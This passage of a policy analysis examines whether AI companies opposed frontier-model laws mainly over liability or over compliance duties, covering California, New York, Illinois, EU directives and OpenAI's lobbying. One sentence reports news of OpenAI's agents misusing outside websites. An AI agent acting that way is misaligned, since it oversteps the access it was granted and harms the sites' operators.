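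According to the committee's September analysis, the cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns". Besides reducing the fine, the legislature dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. It also narrowed the rule on stolen model weights, so that a developer had to report a theft only if someone died or was injured. It is unclear who asked for each change. Wiener's office told the Public Press it could not say, but a spokesperson confirmed that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet.

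Nearly all of these cuts reduced compliance duties or the penalties for breaching them. Companies and their associations kept bargaining even though there was almost no liability left to bargain over by then, so liability was probably not their only serious objection. It may still have been what made them fight in public, while they would have lobbied quietly against any bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

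New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still pending. The act relied on fines instead of damages, but the fines were much larger than California's, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which made it closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was.

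The RAISE Act's ban on release probably did not survive. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators promised to amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the final duties as registering with the state, publishing a safety framework and model reports, and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours. It lists no ban on release. The maximum fines also fell to $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

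The act also lost some of its early-warning function. In September 2025 the Public Press had praised it for making developers report events that raised the risk of harm, such as the theft of a model. In the final version, a theft counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, as in California. Hochul's amendments brought New York's thresholds, its maximum fine for a first violation and much of its wording into line with SB 53. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says she wanted a common benchmark with California. Companies benefit from having one set of rules, so matching California may have reduced their objections, apart from any effect of the smaller fines.

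The industry also opposed the RAISE Act through campaign spending, which was harsher than its letters. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it named Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the State Assembly and a candidate for Congress, as its first target. It targeted him because of a bill with no damages clause, which suggests that liability doesn't fully explain the opposition. But a campaign against one candidate is also a way to warn other legislators, so it is weaker evidence of which clauses the donors disliked.

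### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, goes further than California by requiring audits, but it doesn't create a new duty of care. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The Illinois law could be a better test of the two explanations than SB 53, because it restores a costly compliance duty, audits, without adding liability. If companies that had fought SB 1047 accepted the Illinois audits, that would suggest they had mainly feared liability. If they fought the audits as hard as opponents in California had in 2025, compliance duties would look more important. The law's passage doesn't settle this, since a legislature can pass a bill over the industry's objections. It does show that a frontier model bill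 can become law with an audit requirement, which California removed from SB 53.

### What else had changed by 2025

SB 53 affected far fewer companies than SB 1047. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which the Public Press took to mean five Bay Area companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. It imposes no duties on cloud operators, and start-ups had less reason to fear that Meta would stop publishing its models. Many of the 165 organisations that opposed SB 1047 may have kept quiet about SB 53 because it didn't affect them. Comparing the same six associations across both bills only partly solves this problem, because their members also had less at stake in SB 53.

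The duties also required less new work from the companies still covered. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. By September 2025 most frontier developers had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires safety frameworks too. A company that has already written a framework for the EU needs little extra work to publish a version for California. Opposition could therefore have fallen even if liability had never been a concern.

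Newsom's expert report also changed the argument. After vetoing SB 1047, he commissioned a working group on frontier models, and one of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but Transformer noted that it contained no serious discussion of legal liability. The report gave Wiener proposals that the governor would find awkward to reject, and it gave opponents something to bargain with. The Chamber coalition cited it repeatedly in 2025, usually to argue that SB 53 departed from it. By arguing over how to follow the report, the coalition more or less accepted that it would lead to some law.

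The evidence of risk had grown as well. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. The committee's July analysis of SB 53 quoted both statements. Opponents had called such risks speculative in 2024, but that claim was harder to make after two of the largest developers had reported them.

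National politics had shifted against state regulation of AI. The Trump administration opposed it, and Congress had considered blocking state AI laws altogether. A company had less need to fight a California bill if it expected the federal government to override state law, or if it had decided to spend its money on elections. Some of the apparent fall in opposition between the two bills may therefore be a move from public letters to private meetings, federal lobbying and campaign spending, none of which appears on a committee's list of opponents.

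## How did industry respond to compliance duties and liability proposals in Europe?

In Europe, companies could oppose liability and compliance duties separately, because the EU put them in different laws. The AI Act imposes compliance duties on developers. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes companies pay for injuries from defective software even if they were careful.

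Trade associations asked the Commission to drop the AI Liability Directive, while most frontier developers signed the AI Act's Code of Practice. This suggests that liability worried industry more than compliance duties did. But the AI Act was already law when the developers signed, and the stricter of the two liability directives survived.

### The executives' letter of June 2023

On June 14, 2023, the European Parliament added requirements for generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to its version of the AI Act (The Next Web, 2023). About two weeks later, more than 150 people, mostly business executives, objected in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* (2023). They wrote that companies developing foundation models (also called general-purpose models) would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks".

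The signatories objected to both compliance duties and liability, but most of their letter is about compliance. They complained of a "rigid compliance logic" and asked the EU to set only broad principles, which a body of experts could adapt as the technology changed. They didn't explain where the liability would come from. The Act gave victims no right to damages over these models, so the signatories may have meant its fines, or the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let plaintiffs use some breaches of the Act to support their claims.

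The signatories also wrote that a "duty of care in model development" and safety testing before release "must be enforced", requirements that many opponents of SB 1047 resisted a year later. Yann LeCun of Meta signed the letter and later criticised SB 1047. He may have seen a difference between a broad principle and a detailed statute, or signed without agreeing with every sentence.

Most signatories came from companies such as Heineken, Renault and Siemens, which were more likely to buy AI than to train large models. One exception was Mistral, a French developer whose three founders all signed. The letter is therefore better evidence of what European business in general thought than of what frontier developers feared.

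### Foundation models in the final negotiations

In late 2023, the dispute over foundation models was about whether their developers should have any binding duties. That November, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. In December, EU lawmakers agreed to keep binding duties but applied the strictest ones only to models with systemic risk.

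This dispute shows that some developers opposed compliance duties even when victims couldn't use the law to claim damages. Mistral and Aleph Alpha later signed the Code of Practice, so their opposition didn't last once the duties were law.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI Code in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

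xAI's choice is useful evidence because the Code has three chapters, and the one it signed contains the duties closest to SB 1047's, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. xAI rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. In July 2025 it called the copyright provisions overreach and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Google signed all three chapters but also complained about copyright, along with slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. SB 1047 contained no copyright rules, so the complaints about copyright can't help explain why companies fought it.

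Meta objected more broadly, with its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, writing that month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He was mainly complaining about compliance duties, as Meta did in much of its letter on SB 1047, though a fear of lawsuits may have contributed.

A company might have signed the Code even if it disliked every duty in both the Code and the Act, since the European Commission holds non-signatories to the Act too. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

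### Calls for delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Their request covered the rules for general-purpose models, due to apply that August, and the later rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission refused, though the EU later postponed some of the high-risk rules.

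Much of the lobbying about cost concerned companies that use AI or build it into other products. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603310087*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, leads with the argument that compliance costs are prohibitive for small and medium-sized firms that integrate AI into production. It also argues that the Act makes investment in training infrastructure "virtually impossible", which would affect frontier developers.

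The European Round Table for Industry, a group of leaders of large companies, published a *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* while the EU was negotiating changes to the AI Act. The signatories cited an estimate that complying with regulation may cost around €500 billion a year. Their use of it shows that compliance costs were a popular argument, but the estimate covers regulation in general and doesn't measure what the AI Act costs a model developer.

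### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

Suppose an insulin pump that uses AI to set doses gives a patient a dangerous overdose, and she suspects that the manufacturer trained the system on poor data. In an ordinary fault-based lawsuit, she would have to prove that the company was careless about the data, that its carelessness made the system choose the wrong dose, and that the dose injured her. A doctor could help her prove the last point, but for the first two she would need the company's records and someone who could interpret them.

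Under Article 3 of the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before a claimant sued, if the claimant showed that the claim was plausible. The court would have limited the order to what was necessary and taken steps to protect trade secrets. If the claimant then sued and the company refused to comply with the order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached the relevant duty of care, unless the company could show otherwise.

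Article 4 would have required the court to presume that the company's fault led to the wrong dose if the patient established the fault and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the dose. She would still have had to prove that the dose injured her, and the company could have tried to rebut the presumption. A purely administrative breach, such as failing to register the system with an authority, wouldn't have triggered the presumption, because it was unlikely to have affected the dose.

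The directive didn't cover harm from a human decision if the AI system had only given advice. For example, if a medical pump recommended a dose and a nurse decided to give it, the patient couldn't have used the new rules. Belgium's government warned that companies could exploit this gap by having a person approve whatever the machine recommended.

The proposal would also have affected frontier developers less than its name suggests. The right to disclosure applied only to high-risk systems, which are defined by their intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot wouldn't automatically have qualified. Someone harmed by any other system could have used the presumption of causation only if the court found the causal link "excessively difficult" to prove. In September 2024 a study for the European Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose models, according to the Parliament's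 *AI liability directive*.

The Commission had chosen these modest measures partly because of what companies told it in a public consultation, which drew 233 responses and ended in January 2022. Most businesses that replied thought strict liability would be disproportionate, but more of them, particularly the smaller ones, supported making claims easier to prove. They opposed shifting the burden of proof entirely to the defendant. The Commission left the question of strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance, for a review five years after the rules took effect.

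The Commission also believed that clearer rules would help companies. It cited a 2020 survey in which liability was the most common external obstacle for businesses that planned to use AI but hadn't yet done so, named by 43% of them. These businesses would have been customers of AI developers and may have wanted to know that the developer would pay if something went wrong.

### Who wanted the directive withdrawn

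In a joint statement on January 29, 2025, twelve trade associations called for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive (MedTech Europe, *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive*, 2025). They included the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had also opposed SB 1047, and several other technology groups. Associations of drug companies and household appliance makers also signed, which makes sense because the directive covered professional users of AI as well as its developers.

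The associations argued that the new Product Liability Directive already covered AI, and that the EU should test it before adding more rules. They also feared that the AI Liability Directive would disrupt contracts in which companies agree who pays if a product fails. For example, a model developer might require a start-up that builds on its model to bear most of the risk.

Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, thought such contracts were part of the problem. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* gives his side's argument that large technology companies pass risk down to smaller ones and that joint liability would share it more fairly. If that's right, the associations' claim to represent companies of all sizes hid a conflict of interest among their members, because the largest developers had the most to gain from keeping contracts as they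 were.

National governments had doubts about the directive well before the associations' statement. Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* reported that several had questioned its value before Hungary began chairing their meetings in July 2024. In October, Bertuzzi's *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* (2024) reported that France was leading the opposition. Companies may have lobbied these governments too, but the governments also had their own reasons.

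The Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024) shows how different those reasons were:

| Government | Main objection | Would its objection have helped industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Too complicated, and of too little benefit to victims | No; it suggested putting AI rules in the Product Liability Directive instead |
| Czechia | The need was unproven, and Czech law already had stricter rules that helped victims more | Partly; it would have avoided new rules but kept the strict ones |
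| Denmark | The directive should cover only high-risk systems | Yes; fewer companies would have faced easier claims |

Denmark also feared that if the directive covered every AI system, companies with low-risk products would adopt the AI Act's high-risk safeguards just to protect themselves in court. Liability can therefore create compliance costs even for companies with no legal duty to comply. A company that opposed the directive could have worried about those costs as much as about damages.

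### Why the Commission gave it up

On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, eight days after a new consultation on it began. The official reason was "no foreseeable agreement" (Inside Global Tech, *The Future of the AI Liability Directive*, 2025).

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave further reasons when members of the Parliament questioned her in April. According to Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, she said member states implement directives in different ways, and she favoured regulations, which apply uniformly. She also wanted the EU to carry out the AI Act and simplify its digital rules before proposing anything new.

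Her first reason is hard to reconcile with the original proposal, in which the Commission called a directive "the most suitable instrument" because it would fit smoothly into national law. The Commission could have proposed a regulation instead. Her wish to simplify the rules was closer to what the trade associations had asked for. *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025) relayed an interview in which she said the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape.

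Some people suspected American pressure because the announcement followed a Paris summit where Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI regulation. Officials denied it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have had some influence but notes that the proposal was already in trouble before the summit.

The Parliament was divided. A week after the announcement, its consumer protection committee voted to keep working on liability rules (Kroet, 2025, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*). By May, the same committee considered the directive "premature and unnecessary". Svenja Hahn, a German liberal on the committee, thought product liability and national tort law gave consumers enough ways to claim. Consumer groups disagreed and asked the Commission for new rules to fill the gaps.

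The Commission formally withdrew its AI liability proposal in October 2025. That December, the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the decision in court (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

### The liability law that survived

The Commission had proposed the two liability directives together in September 2022. The one that became law is in some ways much harsher than the other. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect. Pinsent Masons notes that the directive's introductory text names AI systems as an example of software. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026.

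A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient with the insulin pump would have to show that the pump was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone had been careless. If the manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence, or the pump had obviously malfunctioned in normal use, the court would presume a defect. If the technology made her case excessively difficult to prove, she would need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely.

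The table compares the two directives.

| Subject | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault, as national law defines it | A defect, without fault |
| Who can claim | People and businesses | People only |
| Losses | Anything national law compensates | Death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use |
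| Who pays | Providers and users of AI | Manufacturers, importers and sometimes others in the supply chain |
| Disclosure of evidence | For high-risk systems, even before a lawsuit | For any product, during a lawsuit |
| What a court may presume | Breach of duty; link between fault and the AI's output | The defect, its link to the damage, or both |

Several of the opponents' complaints about SB 1047 would also apply to this directive. A manufacturer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and its liability isn't reduced when a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a defective model helped someone commit a crime, the developer could therefore owe the victims full compensation, although it might recover some of the money from others who were liable.

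A court would find it hard to decide whether a model that helps a criminal is defective. It would consider the model's foreseeable uses and any safety rules the model had to meet. It would presume a defect if the developer had broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Victims of a chemical attack might argue that the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks is such a requirement. If the court agreed, victims who showed a breach of that duty would have little left to prove to hold the developer strictly liable.

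The directive limits developers' liability for unknown dangers and modified copies. A developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. It can also argue that the defect arose after release, unless the cause was still under its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the original developer would have had to take some precautions against other people's modifications.

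Free and open-source software is exempt only if the developer makes or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer's project would qualify, but a model that a company releases for free as part of its business might not.

### Why it passed, and how much that proves

The Product Liability Directive was easier to pass partly because it replaced a 1985 law and extended a familiar rule, since member states already had strict liability for defective products. It also covers all kinds of products, including phone apps, so it wasn't aimed at the AI industry. It generally stops member states from keeping stricter or looser rules, which helps companies that sell across Europe. The AI Liability Directive would have let member states keep rules that were better for victims.

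Timing also helped opponents of the AI Liability Directive. Lawmakers suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated version only in July 2024. They adopted the Product Liability Directive that October, and opponents could then point to a new law that overlapped with much of the AI Liability Directive. In their January 2025 statement, the trade associations called the new law a "comprehensive compensation framework". Praising it then supported their case against a second law, so the statement doesn't show that they had wanted the first while it was still a proposal.

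The survival of this directive counts against the idea that industry would accept compliance duties but block any liability. If lobbying against liability had decided the outcome, the strict version should have failed first. Companies may have objected less to liability itself than to a second, unfamiliar set of rules. Or they may have fought both directives and won only where governments already agreed with them.

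It is equally uncertain whether industry objected more to liability than to compliance duties. The associations asked for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive but only for a delay or simplification of the AI Act. But the Act was already law by 2025, so a campaign to repeal it would have been much harder to win. In 2023, when all three measures were still proposals, the signatories of the best-known business letter attacked the AI Act. They had less need to campaign against the AI Liability Directive, because it was on hold pending the Act.

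Lobbying budgets don't show whether liability or compliance duties caused the opposition either. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That total covers every technology law they had an interest in, including those unrelated to AI.

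Frontier developers may also have found the surviving directive more tolerable because it excludes some losses. If a model helped attackers shut down a thousand factories, the owners couldn't use the directive to claim for lost business. The withdrawn directive would have made such claims easier wherever national law allowed them, and SB 1047 might have let California seek damages for some of the same losses. But if the attack killed people, their families could claim under the surviving directive, which doesn't cap what the developer might owe.

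## What have developers asked for in place of state liability?

OpenAI has asked for federal rules to replace state ones, and has sometimes also asked for protection from lawsuits. Anthropic opposed one proposal for such protection in 2026, and three trade associations that had opposed SB 1047 also opposed a California bill that offered it. Most American injury law is state law, so a federal statute that overrides state rules on AI could also block some lawsuits. This makes it hard to separate a wish for federal rules from a wish to avoid liability.

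### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated August 21. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the risks the bill addressed, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with. He thought policy would be less effective if states competed for the same few specialists, and he warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

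In the letter, Kwon mentioned the safety and security protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that this work belongs to the federal government. He didn't mention damages, lawsuits or the duty of reasonable care. He accepted that states could make rules on other AI problems, such as biased hiring software and deepfakes.

As a federal alternative, OpenAI pointed to voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order and three bills in Congress that it supported. According to its letter, the bills would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and strengthened AI education. None of these measures would have required a developer to write a safety protocol or take reasonable care.

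Wiener replied the same day that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law.

Wiener was right about the developers' duties, since Kwon didn't argue that the tests were too hard or the standard of care too vague. But Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board, and those were provisions of the bill too. Wiener had less support for his claim, in a press release copied by the reference site Longterm Wiki, that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that the core provisions were reasonable. OpenAI had said only that it supported "the intent behind some of its provisions"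 and that it was outlining "some of our key concerns", so it may have had others.

According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener also argued that companies would gain nothing by leaving California, because the bill covered any company that did business there. That is a good answer to the warning about companies moving away, but it doesn't address another warning in OpenAI's letter, borrowed from Representative Lofgren, that companies might not release their models in California.

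### Did OpenAI object to state rules of any kind?

The letter fits a rival explanation, that companies opposed SB 1047 because a state was writing it. If that explanation is right, they should also have opposed later state bills on frontier models that left liability out, and accepted similar duties from Congress.

In March 2025, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), answered the Trump administration's request for ideas on AI policy by proposing a partnership between AI companies and the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would receive benefits including classified intelligence about threats and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models, meaning that federal law would override those rules. Lehane's example of a rule to override was SB 1047, although Newsom had vetoed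 it almost six months earlier.

Lehane wrote that the protection would help companies by freeing them from the uncertainty created by "some state-based liability regimes". OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 hadn't mentioned liability, but seven months later the company was describing relief from that kind of law as a liability protection. This suggests that liability was at least part of what it disliked about state rules. Lehane also complained about the number of state AI bills, which he put at 781 so far that year. His federal alternative was voluntary, so OpenAI wasn't yet asking to replace state duties with federal ones.

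Congress did not give the industry pre-emption of state AI laws in 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for binding duties. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress require developers to evaluate and reduce severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, secure their model weights and hire an independent auditor every year. California had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 nine months earlier. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Once this framework was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

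Many of these duties resemble those in SB 1047, which supports the idea that OpenAI cared about who made the rules. But the blueprint doesn't propose banning the release of unreasonably risky models or letting the government claim damages. Its one principle on liability is that the law should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and not provide "blanket safe harbors". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, calls this the hardest piece to pin down and notes that OpenAI specified pre-emption in far more detail.

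The missing detail could determine whether victims can sue. Suppose passengers injured in a chemical attack sue a developer for negligence in state court. Their case could go ahead if Congress had overridden only state statutes on frontier safety, but if it had also overridden state negligence law for these risks, they might have no claim unless the federal statute gave them one. The blueprint's line about accountability fits the narrower override better, but its call to pre-empt "state laws" doesn't rule out the broader one.

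The day after the blueprint came out, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported state frontier laws until a comprehensive federal framework existed, and pre-emption after that. A 269-page draft federal bill, the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", appeared at about the same time. People were soon arguing about its pre-emption measures too, according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi, 2026).

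In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress on September 9 to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws OpenAI had supported, and endorsed four more California bills, on safety assessments, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of gene-synthesis orders.

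This is strong evidence that OpenAI no longer objected to every kind of state rule. The three frontier laws on its list don't let the state sue for damages, but they also lack SB 1047's shutdown and cloud requirements, so it's unclear from the list which difference mattered to OpenAI.

OpenAI may also have changed its mind for other reasons. Lehane wrote that a recent jump in capabilities had led the company to reconsider some of these bills, which it hadn't endorsed before. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, adds that the call followed new reports about OpenAI's agents misusing outside websites, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also gave up little by endorsing the California bills, since all four had already passed the legislature and Newsom signed two of them that same day.

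### California's SB 813, with and without a shield

One of the bills Newsom signed that day, SB 813, had started out as a way to protect companies from lawsuits. Under Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. To be certified, a developer would have had to satisfy one of these organisations that it exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification at the time of an injury would have been a defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one of intentional misconduct.

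The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified application for its self-driving vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the vehicles onto public roads anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The table shows how the pedestrian's family would have fared under three versions of the bill.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit | What the family could do |
|---|---|---|
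| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Recover nothing from the developer or the vehicle company |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless other evidence overcomes this | Sue the vehicle company as usual, and the developer with evidence that it was careless |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit is evidence, but doesn't decide the case | Sue both companies as usual |

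The committee disliked the bill's first version. It thought companies would have a reason not to examine certified products for dangers, because then nobody could later show that they had caused harm intentionally. It also worried that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with the weaker presumption described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

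The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed the bill while it still offered the full defence. The California Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" lacked objective criteria, that the attorney general's office was the wrong place for technical decisions, and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards organisations instead. The Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed the bill, but because they believed the defence would strip injured people of their rights.

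Fear of liability alone can't easily explain these associations' opposition, because certification would have been voluntary and would have given companies near-total immunity. The associations may have expected certification to become compulsory in practice, because a jury might hold its absence against a company. Or their members may have expected to pay so little in damages that the protection wasn't worth the trouble.

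The bill stalled in committee in May 2025, according to the legislation tracker Plural Policy. When the bill came back in January 2026, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions, although the attached cost estimate still mentioned it. The same three associations still opposed the bill. TechNet now objected that it "lacks clear incentives", which might mean that TechNet had always wanted protection from lawsuits, but on easier terms.

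No liability protection survived in the law Newsom signed. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. SB 1047 would have treated a developer's safety protocol in almost the same way. Under the new law, failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself, and no one is required to undergo an audit. The state has until January 2028 to decide how organisations qualify as assessors, though the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. OpenAI endorsed the bill after the liability protection had been removed, so a wish for immunity can't explain its endorsement.

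### Illinois's shield for catastrophes

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from some liability. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on February 4 (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). The bill would protect a developer if its model caused the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The protection would extend to attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have a public safety plan, though the bill had no mechanism for enforcing the plan.

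The word "recklessly" in SB 3444 would shield developers from most negligence claims. A developer is usually reckless only if it knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, so one that carelessly skipped an important test would keep its protection. A company that never looked for a danger might therefore be safer in court than one that looked, found something worrying and still released the model.

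The shield would also apply only when the harm is very large. Suppose a developer's carelessness helps attackers do $900 million of property damage, with no deaths or injuries. The shield wouldn't apply, and the property owners could sue under ordinary law. If the same attack did $1.1 billion of damage, the developer would owe nothing. The bill would therefore remove the financial threat for the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

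OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and would set up a system for reporting incidents. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic had also accepted liability as an incentive for safety in its 2024 letters.

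Two law professors criticised SB 3444 in comments to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for very dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on whether a company acted intentionally or recklessly, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability and has worked with legislators on bills to extend it, called the bill "pretty indefensible". Experts expected the bill to fail. In April 2026 it was still in a Senate committee, with a deadline later that month.

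According to a WIRED report excerpted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that would make developers liable until it backed SB 3444, and its support for that bill's liability shield seemed to mark a change of strategy. Less than two months later, OpenAI rejected "blanket safe harbors" in its federal blueprint. The two positions can be reconciled, because SB 3444 protected only developers who met certain conditions. But those conditions were so easy to meet that the bill came close to a blanket safe harbor, and OpenAI may simply have backed away from its earlier position after the criticism.

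### How much would a company give up for protection?

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that the company valued protection from liability for catastrophes, but it doesn't show that liability caused its opposition to SB 1047. Almost any company would accept such protection if it had to do nothing new in return, and frontier developers were already publishing safety plans by 2026.

A company's willingness to pay for protection is stronger evidence that liability matters a good deal to it than its support for a free shield, which shows only that it would rather not be sued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certification costs $5 million a year and removes nearly all of a developer's liability. A developer that expects to pay an average of $9 million a year in damages should buy it, but one that expects to pay $2 million shouldn't, unless it is very worried about a single ruinous judgment.

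The most useful test of whether liability or duties drive opposition would be a bill that imposed duties as heavy as SB 1047's and gave full liability protection to developers that met them. Support from companies that had fought SB 1047 would suggest that liability was their main objection, while continued opposition would suggest that the duties mattered more. SB 813's first version came closest to such a bill, but it made certification optional and covered every kind of AI, so the associations' opposition may reflect the interests of members that would never train a frontier model.

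### Federal liability bills

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits in a narrower set of cases. It would cover errors that arise when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses a developer's AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model, and it would lose the protection if it had acted recklessly. A doctor who relied on a bad recommendation would remain responsible for her professional judgment. The act would do little to protect a developer whose model helped someone attack a power grid, because the attacker isn't a professional serving a client.

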